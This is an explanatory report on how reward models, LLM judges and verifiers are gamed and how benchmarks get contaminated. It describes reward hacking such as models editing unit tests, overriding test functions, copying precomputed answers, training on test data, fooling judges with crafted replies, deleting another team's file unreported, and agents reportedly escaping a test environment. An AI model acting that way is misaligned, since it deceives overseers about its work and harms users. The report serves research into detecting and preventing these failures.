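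Reward models can favour agreement with the user even without any thumbs-up data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. They took questions for which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The best model preferred the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, and the worst 63%. Ignorance doesn't explain these errors, since each model had scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

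They also tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to agreement with the user. This could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without making the model worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right.

### Longer answers

According to Wang and colleagues, reward hacking most often exploits writing style, above all length. A policy can exploit the usual preference for longer answers by writing more, which raises its score whether or not the extra text helps.

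Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from longer answers in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and artificial preferences between replies in a dialogue (RLCD). Answers grew longer in all three.

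Longer answers can be more informative, so an increase in length doesn't by itself prove that anything went wrong. Singhal and colleagues therefore grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but the gain within each band is zero. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from a similar shift toward longer answers.

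They then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length. It was highest for answers of a chosen length and lower for anything shorter or longer. Simulated annotators compared the policies trained with each reward against the starting model.

| Preference data | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
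|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Even if the simulated annotators favor longer answers, that can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues chose the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. It must have changed in some way besides length, perhaps because the KL penalty discouraged empty padding and pushed it toward more descriptive answers. So RLHF may well have improved the answers, but the experiment undermines the idea that a sophisticated model of human preferences was responsible, since rewarding length alone did about as well.

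The reward model was the main source of the problem. A reward model trained on the original WebGPT data picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, accuracy fell to 52.6%, so most of the original model's advantage over guessing had come from length.

### Correcting for length

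A developer can correct for length when comparing finished models or change the reward during training. The best-known correction for comparisons belongs to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a statistical model to the judge's decisions:

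P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term represents the quality of the model relative to the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and it levels off as the difference grows. To estimate what would happen if the two answers were equally long, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. If the length term is 0.6 and the other two add up to zero, for example, the win rate falls from 65% to 50%.

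Before the correction, the same GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Afterwards the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with the model ranking on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of anonymous answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most ground. Dubois and colleagues note that this would be expected if the developers of those models had been exploiting the benchmark's preference for length.

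Correcting a benchmark does not change the answers users receive. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead changes the reward used in training. A standard reinforcement learning method doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark with an LLM judge, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A rescaled reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The extra length was evidently unnecessary for a high score, although the score still depends on a judge with its own biases.

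Training against length bias can also go too far. Fein and colleagues tested this by having five reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to school mathematics questions. The correct answer had a normal version of about 170 words and a wordy version of about 480. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest model chose it more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, chose it less often when it was wordy, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer.

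All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. When both answers were wrong, they gave a higher score to the one that expressed no doubt. Training a policy against such a reward encourages it to sound confident whether or not it is right.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed that a correction for length can make a policy overconfident. They trained a small Llama model against one of the same reward models, with and without a penalty on each token. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so RLHF alone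 was not the cause. Once longer answers no longer earned a higher reward, training increased expressed confidence, another feature that the reward model overrated.

Researchers usually check a correction to a reward model by scoring a fixed set of answers with the adjusted model. Lamparth and colleagues proved that this check cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. A policy trained on the new reward will write different answers, and the evaluator can't tell from the fixed set what they will be. Of the 30 published corrections they reviewed, none was reported with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. They propose optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward, by training or best-of-n, and measuring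 length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

### Judges that reward the wrong answer

LLM judges share many of these biases. PreferenceHack, a benchmark from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), tests for them by pairing correct answers with wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini rewrote to be longer, to include formatting such as numbered lists, or to sound more positive, while keeping the factual errors. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the correct answer in 92.4% of pairs when the wrong answer had a more positive tone, 48.0% when it had added formatting and 3.9% when it was longer. Choosing at random would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o systematically favored the longer wrong answers.

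The same work shows that a judge can learn to resist a bias its developers know about. The researchers used 80 examples of each disguise to adjust the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, then tested it on 920 others. Its accuracy on the pairs with added length rose from 1.4% to 78.4%. But the 80 examples contained the same disguise as the test, so this is not evidence that the judge would resist a disguise nobody has thought of.

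An answer can score highly without addressing the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. It won 86.5% of comparisons on length-controlled AlpacaEval, where the best verified real model at the time won 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which also use LLM judges. The reply contained text designed to interfere with how the judge read its input. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The null model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9% before the correction for length, which raised it because the reply was short.

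This was a deliberate attack, and no model had learned it in training. Zheng and colleagues developed the reply on other, public prompts and assumed no access to the benchmarks' questions, so keeping them secret would not have prevented the attack. They tried two simple defences, hiding the exact wording of the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text, but neither was enough to stop it. They recommend detectors built specifically for this kind of manipulation.

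A policy can also find a weakness like this by itself. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model solved problems and an LLM judge compared each answer to a reference solution. The training collapsed into answers of fewer than 30 tokens that contained little more than a phrase announcing a solution, and the judge kept marking them as correct.

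Zhao and colleagues then gave ten nearly empty replies of this kind to several judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, the judge from the collapsed run 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 about 1%. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several judgments, did not reliably lower these rates.

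Judges trained on additional examples accepted almost none of the ten test replies. The researchers made these examples by cutting 20,000 model answers down to their opening sentence and labelling them as wrong, then added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test replies appeared in the new data, so the test measured whether the training carried over to replies the judges had not seen. The smaller judge also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, so it had not simply become stricter about everything.

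### Which failures would a routine test catch?

The goblins were a stylistic habit that didn't make answers less accurate, and a reader who found them annoying could ignore them. Sycophancy and false confidence are harder to deal with because the reader usually can't see them. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound, and is told that it is, has no way of knowing that the model would have praised a bad plan too.

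OpenAI notes that the model's habit of using the word "goblin" developed without the falling evaluation score or jump in a training metric that usually reveals a fault. People noticed it because the word is unusual. A simple check could also catch such a habit by giving two successive models the same prompts and listing the words whose frequency changed most, so nobody would have to guess which word to look for. The collapsed training run would be even easier to catch, because a graph of answer length would show it.

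Counting words would not have revealed the problem with the GPT-4o update, and the model passed the tests it was given. To detect sycophancy, developers need prompts for which the pleasing answer differs from the right one, such as the same question asked with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. To detect false confidence, they need to compare how sure the model sounds with how often it is right. In the length-penalty experiment, a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction had worked.

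Tests like these are not hard to run, but somebody has to think of the failure first. Missing one matters more because a misleading habit could spread the way the goblins did. If a reward favours answers that sound certain, and developers train the next model on those answers, that model may learn to sound certain too. Its training data would contain no strange word that developers could search for and filter out.

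## How do models exploit hard-coded reward rules?

A hard-coded reward avoids most of the biases of a reward model. A program that compares a number with an answer key ignores how long or confident a response is, and it stays just as reliable as the policy moves away from its starting model.

A hard-coded rule can reward the wrong thing. Unit tests try only a few cases, so incorrect code can pass them. A check on a report may confirm that three numbers are present but not that they were calculated. A coding agent may even be able to edit the file that contains the tests.

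Some verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that accepts a program's printed output as evidence that the program is correct. The paper proposes testing verifiers before training by running many unusual answers through them and checking whether any wrong ones pass. Most other work looks for such errors after a model has learned to exploit them.

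### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that checks an answer only against the examples in the question. The puzzles describe a set of trains, state which ones go east and which go west, and ask for a rule that explains the difference. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model can also just list the eastbound trains, in this case train 0. The verifier accepts the list because it gives the right direction for both trains, even though it can't predict the direction of any other train. The prompt asked for a pattern in the trains' attributes, so unclear instructions don't explain such answers.

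The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier can't just compare each answer with a reference rule. Helff and colleagues instead give every train and car in the puzzle a new name and run the verifier again on the model's original answer. Colours and other attributes stay the same, so a rule about red cars still gives the right directions. An answer that lists individual trains fails, because the names it uses no longer exist. The check doesn't require a second answer from the model or access to its parameters or reasoning. It also catches lists written as general rules, such as an answer from GPT-5 whose condition was a list of individual cars.

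The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. The table shows the results of three OpenAI models on the 250 hardest. The last column adds the lists back in, which gives roughly the score the original verifier would have given.

| Model | Correct after renaming | Answers that passed only before renaming | Score from the original verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
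| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |

The original verifier would therefore have reversed the ranking of the three models. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini gave no shortcut answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The extra reasoning also produced more real solutions, raising its true accuracy on the hardest puzzles from 8% at low effort to 23% at medium and 44% at high.

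Helff and colleagues attribute the behavior to RLVR, since none of the models they classed as trained without it gave any such answers. That comparison is suggestive at best. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so they could only presume which of its models had RLVR, and two of the three Olmo models known to have had it gave no such answers. The third, Olmo 3.1 32B, gave 13. It had a longer period of reinforcement learning than its predecessor, which gave none.

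A training experiment provides better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on these puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original verifier and the other from the check with new names. The first copy's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its original score kept rising while its renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy never developed a gap. The experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it shows that training with a weak verifier can cause a model to exploit it, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

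The renamed puzzle is in effect a hidden test. New puzzles scored by the original verifier would not have exposed the habit, because a model can list the trains in any puzzle.

### A test that the model can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task for which a program can compute both the proxy reward and the true reward exactly. The task uses the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 26 with 3 × 7 + 5. The model receives one file with the problem and a blank for the answer, and another with the test that checks the answer. It can change either file.

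The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, and the researchers did not use it in training. A hack is any attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the true one. In the example, a model could change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or it could alter the test so that any answer passes.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight openly available models on this task with reinforcement learning alone. Six got better at arithmetic without exploiting the loophole. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit it, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up doing so about 60% of the time.

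The results were very different when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on worked examples, as many developers do. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the solutions kept, fewer than 200, were hacks. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Once reinforcement learning began, most of them started exploiting the loophole within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had hacked before, both hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. They got worse at solving the real problem as hacking spread.

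Not every model was susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked even after seeing the examples, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may be responsible, but they did not test this.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's solutions, almost always altered the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

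### Polluted training data is not test contamination

The hacks in o4-mini's solutions polluted the fine-tuning data and taught the models a way to get the reward without solving the problem. This worked equally well on problems they had never seen. Unlike the contamination discussed so far, it involved no leaked questions or answers, since the reinforcement learning problems were new to the models. A search for overlap between the training and test questions would have found nothing wrong.

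Filtering by the reward did not help either. The researchers followed common practice and kept only solutions that passed the test, which removed failed solutions but not hacks. Goblins could pass from one OpenAI model's answers into the next model's training data in the same way, but here the researchers could measure the effect.

To see how much contamination leads a model to hack, Khalifa and colleagues built smaller fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three small models they tested, reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three sets, and a higher share of hacks only made it reach that rate sooner. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the 5% set and around 50% with the other two. The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number, since the 5% set contained only 100 hacks, about half as many as the original data,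 yet had a far stronger effect on Llama 3.2 3B.

The hacking also spread to another kind of task. The researchers gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. An LLM judge then looked for solutions that returned the expected values instead of computing them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models could not edit these tests, so they must have learned something broader than one trick. The figures depend on the judge, whose agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

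The most effective remedy was to remove the hacks before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly ever hacked during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any method. This requires a way to recognise wrong solutions that pass the test, but the check is needed only once, on a fixed set of examples. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning also preserved honest performance, and comparing the files before and after was enough to detect them. Telling the model not to tamper with the test reduced hacking too, but it damaged performance, and with the stricter wording the model stopped solving any problems.

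### Finding a loophole without examples

Qwen3-4B was fairly resistant to cheating in Countdown-Code, but it learned to cheat almost completely in another environment. In an experiment that Khalifa and colleagues cite, researchers trained it on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews. The environment ran the tests by calling a function whose name appeared in the prompt. If the model's answer included a function with the same name, that function replaced the original, so the model could supply its own test. The prompt did not say that the function could be replaced.

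Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. By step 200, it hacked on about 79% of separate evaluation problems. On another 14%, it gave a correct solution but replaced the test anyway. A copy trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked.

The researchers also tried penalising hacks that a monitor detected. This worked well with a perfect monitor, but one run failed with a monitor that was right 90% of the time. A well-formatted wrong answer earned 0.5 points and an answer that passed earned 3.5. The penalty reduced a detected hack to 0.5 points, so the average reward for hacking was

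0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

When the model couldn't solve a problem, hacking therefore still earned a higher average reward than failing honestly, even though the monitor caught nine out of ten hacks. If the penalty for a detected hack were half a point instead, the average would fall to −0.1. But a heavier penalty would also make training discourage some honest answers more strongly, because the monitor flags those too.

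### Tests that accept wrong code

These experiments used environments with known loopholes, but Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for weaknesses in task collections that developers already use. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software, each with tests that a fix has to pass. R2E-Gym is a similar collection built for training. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect fixes that would pass the tests, then ran each project's own tests on them.

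At least one wrong repair passed on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (29%). Nine of these tasks had a wrong repair pass in the first round of attempts, and five more did in later rounds, when the model could study its earlier failures. On R2E-Gym, with one attempt per task, wrong repairs passed on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result (25%).

Both rates could be underestimates, since a stronger attacker might defeat more of the tests. The R2E-Gym rate is based on only 16 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The SWE-bench sample came from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, and the rate for the other ten could be quite different.

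Models don't necessarily exploit a task just because they can, so Rajan examined 134 sets of results that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. Models scored 14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for difficulty as rated by human programmers. The gap was in the same direction for 123 of the 134 submissions.

Rajan's very small p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, and more submissions can't make up for the small number of tasks. If the 14 weak tasks happened to be easier for models in some way that the human ratings missed, nearly every submission would show the same gap. Adjusting for the ratings had already reduced the gap from 26 points to 14. Even a real effect wouldn't imply deliberate cheating, since a weak test also accepts honest mistakes.

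Extra tests can repair a flawed task, but a language model that writes them can introduce new errors. Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 tasks that needed repair. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution, so training on them would have penalised models for correct answers. An LLM judge that read the tests without running them declared ten of the 11 tasks repaired, but only three were repaired once Rajan discarded every test that rejected the correct solution. Asking for replacement tests raised the number to nine.

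### How often do agents cheat?

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models took shortcuts when an honest solution was available. The models worked as agents with a command line and a Python interpreter, on tasks such as searching a large log for particular errors or making a program run faster. A separate grader recomputed the right answers, and a set of fixed rules searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit:

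- taking answers from files that are not part of the task
- tampering with the code that measures the result
- skipping required steps or inventing their output
- exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads an answer
- fitting the answer to the visible checks
- disrupting the grading

The benchmark scores correctness separately from hacking, so a run can be both correct and a hack. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of correct, precomputed answers next to the log it was supposed to search, and copied them.

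Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%. After pretraining, R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly by imitation. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, but the two models' training differed in other ways too. Reinforcement learning doesn't make hacking inevitable, since Thaman reports that the Claude 4.5 models also had it as part of a broader training process.

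Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by restricting which files the agent could read, protecting the grading code, tightening the required output format, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The largest reduction from any single measure was 41.5%. The starting figure of 6.5% must reflect a different mix of runs from the main results, in which the 13 models' rates average 4.6%.

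The hardened environment removed opportunities to hack but did not change the models, so a model that hacks less often there may still exploit a loophole that its next user has left open. Hacking rates also rose on harder versions of the same tasks with the same loopholes available. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8%, Opus 4.5's to 1.2% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be conclusive on their own, but all 13 rates went up. Rates measured on easy tasks therefore probably underestimate hacking on hard ones.

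More recent models appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

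The two benchmarks count different things, so they don't show that Claude models have become worse since Thaman reported zero for the 4.5 versions. Thaman's six categories all concern how a task is checked. Gray Swan, as Faisal describes it, counts tampering with the scorer, but it also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. That is bad behaviour, but the agent didn't fool a grader, so it fits none of Thaman's categories.

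Thaman's tasks also ran without internet access, so some of the most serious cases could not occur in them. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses another definition, under which an agent cheats when it goes beyond the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Whether an action counts as cheating can therefore depend on how much the rules spell out.

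UK AISI and Thaman also detect exploits differently. UK AISI has a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Thaman uses fixed rules, which are more predictable but can't recognise a strategy nobody anticipated. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had not flagged found no missed exploits. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss many exploits, because models that showed their reasoning gave no explicit justification for 28% of theirs. They justified the other 72%, usually by saying that the shortcut was more efficient.

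*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for such judgments by planting loopholes in an existing set of command-line tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one. Efroni also varies how much the prompt reveals about the loophole, to test whether a warning can prevent exploits that it does not describe. The method reliably counts exploits of the planted loopholes, but an agent that cheated in a different way could still pass as honest.

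## How do test questions leak into training, and how is a clean split made?

Even with a reliable scorer, a test result is misleading if the model has already been trained on the questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, lists three ways benchmark questions get into training data: web pages quote them, developers build synthetic data from them, and public datasets include files meant for evaluation.

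### Web pages, training sets and mislabelled files

Web pages are the hardest to control because there are so many of them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that can find an exact phrase in web-scale collections of text. Its developers used it to look for benchmark questions and traced examples from seven benchmarks to the web pages they leaked from.

Such copies make up a tiny part of the training data. The K2-Horizon team searched theirs for questions from 208 benchmarks and found matches in 0.026% of the documents in the worst-affected portion. But benchmarks are small too. At that rate, a million documents would include 260 with matches, enough to hold every question of a 250-question test.

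Test questions can also enter later, when developers assemble problems for reinforcement learning. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the reinforcement learning data they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the institute had reported results. The model scored 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The preference data contained no copies, so Spiesberger and colleagues credit the first rise to better reasoning. They think the second rise, 4.5 points of the total 14.9-point gain, probably came from training on the test.

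The model can't have memorised all the leaked puzzles, because recalling half the test perfectly would have raised its score to about 64%. The institute has since corrected the error. People could find the error only because the institute publishes its training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose data are secret.

A misleading name can cause a leak. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a small base model, a benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor, and asked them to raise the model's score. The rules forbade training on test data. One benchmark, BFCL, checks whether a model can call software functions correctly. Its Hugging Face page offers a subset named "train" that holds the evaluation data. Over 12 BFCL runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on that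 subset for three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but they report that the agent often failed to recognise what the data was, and that OpenAI's models wrote in their notes about avoiding test contamination.

An LLM judge reviewed the code of every run, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. In the study's most striking result, the same agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. This comparison is fair only if the judge caught every run that used the mislabelled file, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may make mistakes.

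A wider audit produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training script and added "_custom" to the function names, leaving the logic and test cases unchanged. In another it used a public collection of programming instructions that contains problems derived from HumanEval. A developer could easily make this last mistake unknowingly, because the collection's name doesn't include the benchmark's.

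### The Skywork reward models

Benchmarks for reward models can leak too. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better answer a higher score. Most of the prompts came from existing public sets, such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

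In October 2024, a reward model from the Chinese company Kunlun ranked first on RewardBench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that they trained it on about 82,000 preference pairs, all from public datasets. While they were writing the paper, RewardBench's maintainers told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

Those prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. To make it, researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generated a plausible question. The cause of the leak is still unconfirmed, but the maintainers suspect that Llama had been trained on prompts found in RewardBench and was reproducing them from memory. If so, the questions reached the dataset through the model's parameters, without anyone copying a file.

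Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' script, which looks for shared runs of seven to thirteen words, on their own data and on two other popular preference datasets. They then removed the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra.

| Preference dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, before cleaning | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, after cleaning | 445 | 460 |
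| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

Cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of affected test prompts fell by only a third. Each affected test prompt had about eight matches in the training data before cleaning, and most still had one afterwards. Many rival models on the leaderboard were trained on the other two datasets, so Skywork was not the only one with this problem.

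Liu and colleagues then retrained their models on the cleaned data, and the scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger. If the leaked prompts had been inflating the scores, removing those prompts should have lowered them. Removing the remaining matches as well made almost no further difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's, but they did not test this. The new runs also used a small validation set to decide when to stop training, so the data may not have been the only change. The rise could also be chance. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, later tested both versions of the larger model on mostly new prompts. The original scored 75.8 and the cleaned version 75.3. This half-point loss, after a half-point gain on the earlier benchmark, looks more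 like noise than an effect of the cleaning.

### Why overlap does not prove an inflated score

The content of a leak matters as much as its size. If a mathematics problem leaks with its solution, the model has already seen the answer. Each RewardBench item tests whether a model can pick the better of two particular answers, but a training pair with the same prompt will usually contain two other answers, so having seen the prompt helps little. A match may also be a coincidence. The eight words "Write a Python function that takes a list" could open thousands of unrelated exercises.

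Developers often estimate the effect of leaked questions by comparing a model's accuracy on questions that match text in its training data with its accuracy on those that don't. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) traces this method back to GPT-3 and reports that Meta, using a version of it for Llama 3, estimated possible gains of up to 8 points on one common-sense benchmark and 14 on another. But leaked questions may be easier than the rest, in which case a model would do better on them even if it had never seen them. Spiesberger and colleagues found that among problems from the programming contest site CodeForces, the easier ones were more likely to have a duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. Retraining without the leaked items, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires another training run.

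A model can also forget test questions it has seen. Bordt and colleagues planted benchmark questions in pretraining data, with up to 144 copies of each, and held out others for comparison. They measured training length in units named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, each about 20 tokens per parameter. In a 774-million-parameter model trained for one unit, four copies raised accuracy from 49% to 65%. They then gave a 124-million-parameter model all the planted copies between its first and second units. After five more units of clean text, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones.

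The result largely held on a larger model. Bordt and colleagues took OLMo-7B partway through its pretraining and inserted four copies of every question from four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared. An advantage of about two points remained on two of the benchmarks.

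Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, the direct contribution of an earlier update shrinks by a factor of 1 − γλ per step. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Forgetting was faster than this in the experiments, so Bordt and colleagues use the calculation as a cautious estimate for models too expensive to test. It suggests that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first tenth of its training data by the end of training.

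Forgetting depended on a steady supply of new text. When the small model cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead, it never lost all of its advantage on the planted questions. Copies spread evenly throughout training had the strongest lasting effect, and larger models retained more. Four copies in 7 billion tokens raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and that of a model with 1.6 billion parameters by 20.

 

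A leak early in pretraining may do no harm, because the model can forget the test questions as it trains on more text. When questions leak into reinforcement learning data, as with ZebraLogic, the model has little chance to forget them, because post-training comes last and little new text follows it. RLVR may also repeat the same questions for hundreds of passes.

### Dividing the data

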